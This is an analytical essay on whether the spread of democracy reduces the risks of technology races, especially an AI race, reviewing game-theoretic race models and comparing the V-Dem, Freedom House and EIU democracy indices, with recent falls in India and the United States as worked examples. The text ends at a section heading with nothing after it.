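# Global trends in democracy and the risks of technology races

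## The claim and the terms it uses

A technology race is a contest to be first with a powerful technology, in which effort spent on safety slows a competitor down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a study of such races, opens with the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War. Physicists worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, but the United States continued, in part because it feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb. Writers on the long-term future fear a similar pattern with artificial intelligence (AI), most likely between the United States and China. Some of them mention the spread of democracy as one remedy.

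The argument goes roughly like this. Democracies rarely or never fight each other, and they seem to cooperate more readily than other states do. Governments that do not fear each other have less reason to hurry and an easier time reaching agreements. In a more democratic world, then, fewer dangerous races would start, and those that did start would run more carefully. As premises:

1. The world is becoming more democratic, or could become so.
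2. Democracies fight each other less than other states do, and cooperate more.
3. This holds for dangerous technologies.
4. It holds for AI.

The conclusion is that a shift toward democracy lowers the risk from technology races, the AI race included.

Premise 1 combines two claims. "Is becoming" is a forecast, and it is hard to defend because the main indices have recorded more decline than advance for over a decade. "Could become" concerns what governments, donors and citizens might bring about. Someone who accepts only "could become" may still recommend promoting democracy, but can't rely on the trend for reassurance. Premises 3 and 4 also need separate support, because countries can avoid war without being careful about technology. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, raced each other to the Moon without fighting a war over it. If each of the four premises has a 70 percent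 chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent, though the conclusion might still hold for some other reason.

### Where the argument appears

The claim appears more often as an aside than as a developed argument. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) expected governments to control the development of advanced AI, or at least to work closely with the companies, and worried that hostility between governments would tempt them to skimp on safety. Besides stronger arms control, Tomasik listed seven things that might help, such as better international institutions, treaties and verification. The last was "trade, democracy, and other forces that historically have reduced the likelihood of war". Tomasik did not discuss democracy's role further or explain why fewer wars should mean safer AI. Tomasik's best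 hope was a world government with a monopoly on military development.

Barnes and Buhl (2021), in *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*, start from the premise that democracies have gone to war less often than other states. They add that conflict between great powers might make an AI arms race more likely and cooperation on other catastrophic risks harder, so reducing that conflict might reduce the risk. They suggest several ways democracy could reduce conflict. Elected leaders have to follow voters, who may dislike war more than leaders do; habits of deliberation and tolerance may keep disputes from turning violent; and societies that give weight to the interests of outsiders may be less nationalistic.

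Barnes and Buhl hedge all of this heavily. If voters are keener on war than their leaders, the effect of elections reverses, and the link between democracy and peace may come from wealth. They also note that free speech can help dangerous technical knowledge spread, which bears directly on premise 3. The piece was a three-week starter project for a research internship, which suggests the argument has had little attention.

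Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) state the claim more formally in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology and, in a short passage, let regime type vary. Democracies in the model care more about avoiding disaster than autocracies do, and greater average concern about disaster makes the race safer or leaves its safety unchanged. Autocracies also make democracies less careful, since a democracy facing a corner-cutting autocracy chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. But the model assumes that democracies take extra care, by analogy with research on how they limit casualties in war. It therefore shows what follows if premise 3 is at least partly true, without providing evidence for the premise itself.

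Other sources make only parts of the argument. *Democratic Resilience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists peace between established democracies as an advantage of democracy in a world prone to catastrophes. In the forum comments on *A hack to solve all of humanity's major problems*, one commenter asks whether more democracies would really lower the risks from AI and pandemics, given how little existing democracies do about either. The reply is a confident yes, on the grounds that autocrats answer to nobody and act more recklessly.

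Some long-term defences of democracy don't depend on this claim. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) bases its case on public goods, peaceful redistribution, the correction of errors and room for different ways of life. Causation may also run in the other direction. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would itself undermine liberal democracy. If they are right, a world without such a race would be more likely to be democratic, even if democracy did nothing to prevent the race.

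### What makes a contest a technology race

Stafford and colleagues distinguish risky technology races from ordinary competition by the kind of loss involved. When two phone makers hurry to release the next handset, the loser mostly loses money. In economists' models of patent races, the waste is largely what the losing firms spend on research without winning the prize. In a risky technology race, the loss comes from a disaster that harms winner and loser alike, and often people in countries that never took part. Each competitor must keep deciding whether to use the technology now or wait until it is better understood.

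The kind of danger is therefore what matters, and companies can run a technology race as well as states can. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which reports on role-playing games about the future of AI, describes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. In most games, the states raced through their companies. Two laboratories in the same democratic country can also race each other, and elections abroad will not slow them down. Supporters of the democracy argument seldom mention this difficulty.

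A military build-up with known weapons also differs from a race for a new technology. When a state adds a hundred missiles of a type already in service, the technology stays fixed, and the main dangers, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, are war and wasted money. A race for a new technology may give the winner a sudden jump in power. It can also end in disaster without an attack, because the development work is itself hazardous. A pathogen could escape, for example, or a system could fail unexpectedly. States have more control over that hazard than over the outbreak of war, since they can always slow down and test. So even perfect evidence that democracies avoid war with each other would cover only part of the danger.

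Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see three dangers in an American race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake the United States, the race may trigger a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They also observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so rivals can easily disagree about who is ahead. That difference alone might stop a pattern that held for bombs and missiles from holding for AI. It is also unclear to what extent both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American haste could change that.

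### Four kinds of government

Regime type means the kind of government a state has, judged by how its rulers gain power and what limits them. The usual division into four types follows the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project, based in Sweden.

- A liberal democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, and its courts, legislature and laws also constrain the executive and protect civil liberties. Denmark is an example.
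- An electoral democracy has the free and fair elections, and the freedoms that make them meaningful, but weaker limits on the executive. Brazil is an example.
- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to count as democratic, as in Turkey.
- A closed autocracy has no meaningful multiparty election for its chief executive or legislature, as in China.

"Democracy" without an adjective covers liberal and electoral democracies, and "autocracy" covers electoral and closed autocracies. Democratization is sustained movement toward democracy from any starting level, and autocratization is sustained movement away from it. A closed autocracy that begins to hold rigged multiparty elections has therefore democratized a little without becoming a democracy, and premise 2 does not cover such a country.

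The categories also combine features that may have different effects. Barnes and Buhl split liberal democracy into seven features, including competitive elections, the competence of voters and legal limits on government. They suspect that the liberal features may do more for peace than voting does. If so, a spread of electoral democracies with weak courts would bring less safety than a count of democracies suggests.

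### One state, two states, the whole world

Premise 2 is about pairs of states, while the conclusion is about the world. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- The single-state claim: a democracy behaves better towards everyone.
- The pair claim: two democracies behave better towards each other.
- The whole-world claim: a world with more democracies is safer overall.

The forum reply about reckless autocrats is a single-state claim, as is Barnes and Buhl's observation that democracies go to war less often. *Democratic Resilience* makes the pair claim. The argument's conclusion depends on the whole-world claim, which does not follow from the pair claim.

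In this example, which uses invented numbers, three countries, A, B and C, are racing for the same technology. Each country skips some safety tests because of each rival. It skips one test if both countries are democracies, two if both are autocracies, and four if one is a democracy and the other an autocracy (a mixed pair). For each pair, the table adds the number of tests one country skips to the number the other skips.

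| Democracies | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| A | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| A and B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The pair claim is true throughout, since two democracies skip fewer tests than any other pair. The single-state claim is false because, with two autocratic rivals, A skips four tests as an autocracy and eight as a democracy. The whole-world claim is also false. The three states skip 12 tests in total when none is a democracy and 18 when two are. The total falls below 12 only when the last autocracy becomes a democracy.

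If a democratic pair skips *d* tests, an autocratic pair *a* and a mixed pair *m*, then two democracies out of three states are worse than none whenever *d* + 2*m* is greater than 3*a*. If mixed pairs were no worse than autocratic ones, each new democracy would lower the total or leave it unchanged, and the hopeful conclusion would follow from the pair claim. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach their reassuring result in a model where mixed pairs are no worse. The model includes a measure of enmity, meaning how much worse a state finds a rival's safe victory than its own, but a difference of regime does not raise it. Much of the argument depends on whether real mixed pairs are more hostile than autocratic ones, which is a question of fact.

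One difficulty specific to the pair claim is that democracies tend to have other things in common. Stafford and colleagues think it unlikely that the United Kingdom would trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. That sounds right, but the United Kingdom and the United States are also allies, so the example supports equally well the claim that allies do not race each other.

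Democracy does not ensure good behaviour in an older scenario from Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a 1991 book on nanotechnology (building materials and machines molecule by molecule). The three competitors are all democratic. Japan takes the lead, Europe looks on its progress with hostility, and the United States joins late. All sides begin military programmes, some of them secret. In a second scenario from Foresight Institute, the collapse of communism makes the world freer and more democratic, while the fading Soviet threat loosens the ties between the existing democracies. Scenarios prove nothing, but this one suggests a plausible confounder (a third factor behind both the democracy and the good behaviour). The democracies of the Cold War may have cooperated because they shared an enemy.

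### What would count as lower risk

Race risk here means the chance that a technology race leads to disaster through an accident, a loss of control or a war. It excludes the danger of being overtaken, which is a serious loss for one country but a gain for its rival. Democracy could lower race risk in three ways, each of which needs its own evidence.

There could be fewer racers. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil as states that have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but stay out of the race. But in their model, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when two rivals know they are close, so the withdrawal of a distant third may change little.

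Each racer could take more care. The single-state claim treats care as a fairly steady trait of a country, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They were individuals in a game, not governments with parliaments and regulators, so the result applies only loosely to countries. Still, it is a reason to look at how democracies behave when they are losing.

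The racers could also make agreements that hold. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it, and it does not require either side to be a democracy. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer joint restraint if it could count on the other, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. In their view, the obstacle is doubt about what the rival is doing. Democracy would then help to the extent that it makes a government's promises easier to believe or its laboratories easier to inspect, and a democracy and a non-democracy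 might still keep an agreement if verification were good enough.

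## How racing raises risk, and where regime type could enter

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models an AI race, and many later studies build on it. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 exposes everyone to a 20% chance of disaster.

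A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

### Why the leader cuts corners

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s* and the follower lets it win, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower can win instead by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*, which is then roughly what it can expect. Undercutting the leader pays if

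*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants the highest safety level at which it still wins, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

Starting from the first row, halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead.

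In the second row, the leader can't take more care without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. That would give the follower an expected value of almost 0.4, compared with 0.35 from letting the leader win. If both teams took full precautions, the leader's expected value would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. But the follower could then do better still by dropping its safety level to just under 0.7 and winning. An agreement to take full precautions would therefore help both teams only if the follower could be held to it.

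### Where regime type fits

The model does not distinguish democracies from autocracies, but regime type could change several of its parameters, most obviously enmity. If democracies find each other less threatening, as research on peace between democracies suggests, a democratic follower would have less reason to undercut a democratic leader. But the calculation uses only the follower's enmity, so when an autocracy trails a democracy, safety depends on how the autocracy views a democratic victory, not on the democracy's goodwill.

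Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish enmity that comes from an existing rivalry, such as that between the United States and Nazi Germany, from enmity that comes from the technology itself. Losing a race to build the next fighter jet does a country little harm, even if a bitter rival wins, but losing a race for a technology that brings dominance could harm it greatly. Shared democracy might soften the rivalry, but it doesn't change how much power the technology gives the winner.

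Regime type could also affect how much a government fears disaster, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The same idea applies to the two-team case. If the follower suffers an extra loss *L* from a disaster, the leader can raise its safety level to *D*(1 + *L*)/*e*. With a lead *D* of 0.3, enmity *e* of 1 and *L* of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. The leader's own fear doesn't affect the risk, because the leader already takes as much care as it can without losing. A cautious democracy therefore makes this race safer when it is behind, but not when it is ahead. If luck also helps decide who wins, both sides' caution affects the risk.

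An alliance of democracies could change the lead or the number of teams. If enmity is 1 and teams know all capabilities, each of which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the model's average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the top two. Merging teams can widen that gap, and some proposals for a democratic lead in AI rely on similar reasoning.

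However, whether a merger lowers or raises risk depends on which teams merge. Suppose two democracies have capabilities of 1 and 0.7, an autocracy has 0.4, and enmity is 1 throughout. If the democracies merge and keep a capability of 1, the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. Now suppose the autocracy leads with 1 and two democracies have 0.4 each. If merging lifts the democracies to 0.7, the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

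A longer lead is not safer in every model. Stafford and colleagues studied when a country that is behind deploys a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, that country holds back unless it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. An alliance that lengthened its lead while frightening its rival could therefore increase the danger.

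### Whether openness makes a race safer

Open societies reveal more about their progress, which sounds like an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues found that it could be a danger. They compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Possible capabilities | Enmity | Nobody's known | Own known | All known |
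|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are known, the winner takes risks whenever the top two teams are close, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is therefore the most dangerous case in the first row, but in the second, where capability varies less and enmity is lower, it is safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Total ignorance is safest in both rows, but no government can choose it.

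Emery-Xu and colleagues traced much of the danger to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model, which adds luck, the odds that the higher-scoring team wins are exp(decisiveness × its lead in score). A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5 and 99% of the time if it is 50. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limit as decisiveness approaches infinity. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by too little to be worthwhile.

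Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples suggest that openness can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Believable openness might have prevented that build-up. In contrast, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was further along than the United States had thought, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme new priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so we can't infer from them which effect is more common.

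In both models, the two sides are equally well informed, so neither model covers a race between an open democracy and a secretive autocracy. In such a race, the autocracy can see how close the two sides are, while the democracy has to guess.

The teams in these models also choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. If the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further, and each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop. If they learn this slowly enough, both may race until disaster. Learning faster can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Openness about strength can intensify a race, while openness about conduct usually makes it easier to end one, and a democracy is likely to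 reveal some of both.

### When self-interest is enough to stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so there is a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. A state that pauses poses no risk of disaster if it wins, but it is less likely to win.

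The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe victory. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1 and works much like enmity. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let *B* be 0.15 divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − exp(−*B*)) / 0.15 − 1.

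It prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ 0.85 × *W* × *q* × (exp(*B*) − 1) / 0.15 − 1.

For two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race otherwise. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

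Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. So if shared democracy made defeat less frightening, it would make a pause easier. But two autocracies that feared disaster enough would also pause.

A lead of 0.3 lowers the risk of disaster, even though it makes a complete pause harder to reach. The leading state pauses whatever its rival does, but the follower pauses only if *C* is at least 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from about 5% to 18%. If only the follower races, the chance of disaster is roughly 3%, compared with 15% when both race.

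Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and AI safety summits since 2023. These are decent evidence of concern, but weaker evidence that a government would give up a lead. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also disputes the intuition that a large enough catastrophe must deter racing, since leaders may regard coming second as infinitely bad. Roussel and colleagues' result depends partly on capping the winner's advantage at 1. If it were 3, the lower threshold for two equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 6.8.

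Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern for two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. When the danger is low, the firms cannot keep holding back together. When it is moderate, they may either race or hold back together, and when it is high, racing regardless of what the rival does no longer makes sense. If firms can hide their progress for a while before deployment, restraint is harder to sustain at moderate levels of danger, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

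### When a leader shares its discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a leader shares discoveries to keep its rival out of the race, and the pact holds only under certain conditions. In the model, each discovery is immediately useful, but research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Some unknown future discovery will bring transformative AI, the prize in the race. Under the pact, the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between the two states constant. If either side cheats, both race from then on.

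When each discovery is valuable enough that a follower would keep researching however far behind it was, the pact may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one worked case, it holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the follower would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader feels too safe to share and the race continues. A democratic alliance that pulled far ahead could likewise lose its reason to bargain.

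Sharing discoveries can sometimes sustain an agreement not to race when payments cannot. A follower that accepts payments falls further behind, until the leader can safely stop paying. The follower expects this, so it refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to threaten a return to the race. The agreement can survive even if the leader cannot detect secret research, for example when accidents would do serious harm or the prize is a long way off.

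The paper's real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and the 1968 text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. A democracy and an autocracy led the talks, so the bargain did not depend on shared democracy. The bargain's effect is harder to judge, since some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

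### What the models leave out

Domestic politics is the most serious omission for an argument about democracy. Most of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, without elections, courts or a legislature, so a democracy and an autocracy with the same capability, enmity and fear of disaster would behave identically in them. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the omission and note that a party facing a presidential election every four years may make short-term choices that harm the country's long-term interests.

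States also contain rival firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three competing laboratories on the way from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories raced, they took 18 months and the risk of catastrophe was 75%. When they followed a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they took 69 months and the risk was about 4%. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. When only one laboratory slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals also slowed, but not to that pace.

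Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

The simpler models also cannot represent a promise that someone breaks later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has been learning much of what it knows from the leader. If both stop, computing power continues to grow, so each month of the pause increases how fast a country could progress if it secretly restarted. After two years, the follower could catch up in less than six months. Each side has to watch the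 other more and more closely, and in Gan's example the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. Regime type could matter a good deal, since a free press and independent courts may make secret projects harder to hide. But a democracy racing an autocracy would still have to monitor it, and that cost alone could rule out a pause.

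## Measured trends in democracy since the 1970s

The hopeful argument begins with the claim that the world is becoming more democratic, or could become so. A country's level of democracy can't be measured directly, so a few organisations ask people who know the country to answer questions about it, and turn the answers into a number. The three best-known indices come from V-Dem, the American non-profit Freedom House, and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which belongs to the same group as *The Economist*. These organisations ask different people different questions and combine the answers in their own ways, so their results sometimes conflict for a country, and lately for the direction of the whole world.

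### From judgements to scores

V-Dem relies on more than 4,200 outside experts, 61 percent of whom were born in the main country they rate or live there (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). Each expert answers narrow questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines the answers, adjusts for differences in how strict and reliable the experts are, and gives each score a margin of uncertainty.

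The answers feed two components. The electoral index covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials really hold power, and freedom of expression and association. The liberal component covers the courts, the legislature, the rule of law and civil liberties. V-Dem combines the two into its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1:

Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × *E* + 0.25 × *L* + 0.5 × *E* × *L*

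*L* is the liberal component. *E* is the electoral index raised to the power of 1.585, which lowers weak electoral scores, so an index of 0.5 counts as only 0.33. Because of the last term, strength in one component can't fully make up for weakness in the other. Singapore's liberal component was 0.77 in 2025, slightly above the United States' 0.75. But its electoral index was 0.43, compared with 0.74 for the United States, and its overall score was 0.36, compared with 0.57.

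V-Dem sorts countries into four regime types by applying cut-off points to the same data. To count as a democracy, a country needs sufficiently free multiparty elections and an electoral index above 0.5. Two countries just either side of that cut-off may be nearly identical. In a commentary included in Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs arbitrary.

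Analysts at Freedom House and outside advisers give each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, ten about political rights and fifteen about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. These points determine whether the country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

The EIU scores countries on 60 indicators in five categories: elections, civil liberties, the functioning of government, political participation and political culture. Each category gets a score from 0 to 10, and the overall score is their simple average, according to the data platform Knoema. According to the Indian research group SPRF, the EIU classifies countries scoring 8 or more as full democracies, from 6 up to 8 as flawed democracies, from 4 up to 6 as hybrid regimes, and below 4 as authoritarian.

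EIU's participation and political culture categories include factors that V-Dem's main index leaves out, such as turnout and public confidence. Denmark rises from seventh place to third in EIU's *Democracy Index 2025*, largely because Danes gained confidence in their government during its stand-off with the United States over Greenland. That added confidence may well be good for Danish democracy, but it is separate from whether a court can overrule a minister.

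### How many democracies there are

Portugal's Carnation Revolution of 1974 began what political scientists call the third wave of democratization. V-Dem counts 36 democracies in 1975 and 95 at the peak in 2016. Part of the increase came from new states, such as the Baltic countries after the Soviet Union broke up. At the end of 2025 there were 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, the second consecutive year in which autocracies outnumbered democracies.

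A fall of eight democracies in nine years is small compared with the uncertainty in the count. V-Dem can't confidently classify 21 countries near the line between democracy and autocracy. Thirteen that it counts as democracies, including Kenya and Nigeria, could be autocracies, and eight that it counts as autocracies, including Mexico and Indonesia, could be democracies. The true number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The top of that range equals the 2016 peak, which is also uncertain, so the count alone is weak evidence of decline.

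The mix of regimes has changed more clearly than the total number of democracies. Between 2009 and 2025, the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 to 31, while the number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56. Countries mostly kept their elections but lost some of the limits on their executives. If Barnes and Buhl are right to suspect that legal limits on government do more for peace than voting does, this shift matters more than the loss of eight democracies. The number of closed autocracies also rose, from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025.

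Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) lists 88 Free countries, compared with 87 in 2005, and 76 of those 87 stayed Free throughout. Yet the share of the world's people who live in Free countries fell from 46 percent to 21 percent over the same two decades.

### What weighting does to the trend

A simple average across countries gives Timor-Leste as much weight as India. Nord and colleagues also weight each country's Liberal Democracy Index by population, territory and size of economy, and ask when the world was last at its 2025 level.

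| Weighted by | Peak | Fall since the peak | 2025 level matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (country average) | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Territory | not stated | not stated | 1989 |
| Economic output (GDP) | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

The "back to 1978" headline depends on how countries are weighted, and V-Dem's own researchers disagree about this. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people, and they do not think progress in small countries makes up for decline in large ones. The four principal investigators generally prefer to weight countries equally. They point out that India or the United States may be driving much of a population-weighted trend, and they consider some of the report's conclusions about global decline overstated.

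The population-weighted average describes the political life of an average person, and the unweighted average describes an average state. Neither fits a technology race very well, because most people and most states will never take part in one. Weighting by economic output better reflects which countries have the resources to race, and for AI, weighting by AI computing power would be better still. The trend is worst when countries are weighted by output. In 2000, countries with high scores held most of the world's wealth. Since then, China's economy has grown enormously under a closed autocracy, and in 2025 the score of the United States dropped.

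### The example of India

India is the clearest case of one country changing a global figure. Its Liberal Democracy Index fell from about 0.57 in 2008 to 0.26 in 2025. Nord and colleagues attribute the decline to a slow dismantling of institutions under Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party, including pressure on the media, harassment of critical journalists, and attacks on civil society and the opposition.

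India has almost 1.5 billion people, about 18 percent of humanity. Multiplying its fall of 0.31 by its weight gives a rough estimate of its effect on each average. The weight is 1/179 in the country average and 0.18 in the population-weighted average.

| Average | World's fall since its peak | India's contribution | India's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By country | 0.041 | 0.0017 | 4% |
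| By population | 0.117 | 0.056 | 48% |

The calculation ignores changes in India's share of world population, which were small. By this estimate, India accounts for nearly half of the decline for the average person but has little effect on the average across countries.

The regime categories magnify the effect because each country counts entirely as a democracy or an autocracy. V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2017. The share of the world's people living in democracies fell from 50 percent in 2005 to 26 percent in 2025, and India's reclassification accounts for about 18 points of that 24-point drop.

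India scores 0.38 on V-Dem's electoral index, with a standard deviation of 0.05, well below the 0.5 cutoff for a democracy. V-Dem ranks it 105th out of 179 countries. Other indices rate India more favorably. The EIU gave it 6.96 for 2025 and ranked it 47th out of 167, as a flawed democracy, even after one of the year's larger falls. Freedom House moved India from Free to Partly Free in its edition covering 2020, which explains most of the drop from 46 to 21 percent in the share of the world's population living in Free countries.

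This disagreement also affects the second premise of the hopeful argument, which is about how democracies treat each other. The EIU classifies both India and the United States as democracies, while V-Dem classifies only the United States as one. A researcher testing whether democracies cooperate more has to choose how to classify India before looking at the evidence, and that choice affects every pair of countries that includes India.

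### The United States in three indices

V-Dem reclassified the United States as an electoral democracy in 2025, after more than 50 years as a liberal democracy. All three indices lowered its score, but by very different amounts.

| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as a share of the scale | Category in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% | Electoral democracy |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 3% | Free |
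| EIU (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% | Flawed democracy |

The United States' score fell six times as much on V-Dem's scale as on Freedom House's, and nine times as much as on the EIU's. The V-Dem decline moved the country from 20th place to 51st and was its largest one-year drop in data going back to 1789. Nord and colleagues found only six larger one-year drops anywhere since 2000. Military coups caused five of them, and the Tunisian president's seizure of power from parliament caused the sixth.

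The organisations broadly agree about what went wrong. V-Dem's experts lowered the score for legislative limits on the president from 0.86 to 0.61 because Congress had become unlikely to question or investigate the executive. The score for judicial limits fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The EIU lowered its rating for the functioning of government from 6.43 to 5.71, citing cuts to the civil service and a loss of transparency, but credited the courts with restraining the executive. Freedom House mentioned gridlock in Congress and presidents acting alone, and attributed a 12-point loss over two decades to administrations of both parties.

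Much of the difference in size comes from the indexes' different categories and weights. Each EIU category makes up a fifth of the total, so the fall of 0.72 in the functioning of government lowered the overall score by only 0.14. Scores for elections and participation were high and did not change, which kept the overall score up. V-Dem's index has no category for participation in the EIU's sense, and it gives legislative and judicial limits far more weight.

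V-Dem's figure could also have fallen further. Its experts rate the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still uses their rating of the 2024 presidential election, which they judged free and fair. The next edition will include the November 2026 midterm elections. However, V-Dem notes that the United States might still be a liberal democracy, given the margin of error.

The United States remains a democracy in all three indices, so its decline does not change the count of 87. The decline may still matter for the argument about races, because the American scores that fell most were those for legislative oversight and freedom of expression, which affect how easily a government can keep a project secret. A model that classifies countries only as democracies or autocracies would not capture this change.

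### Why the indices disagree about 2025

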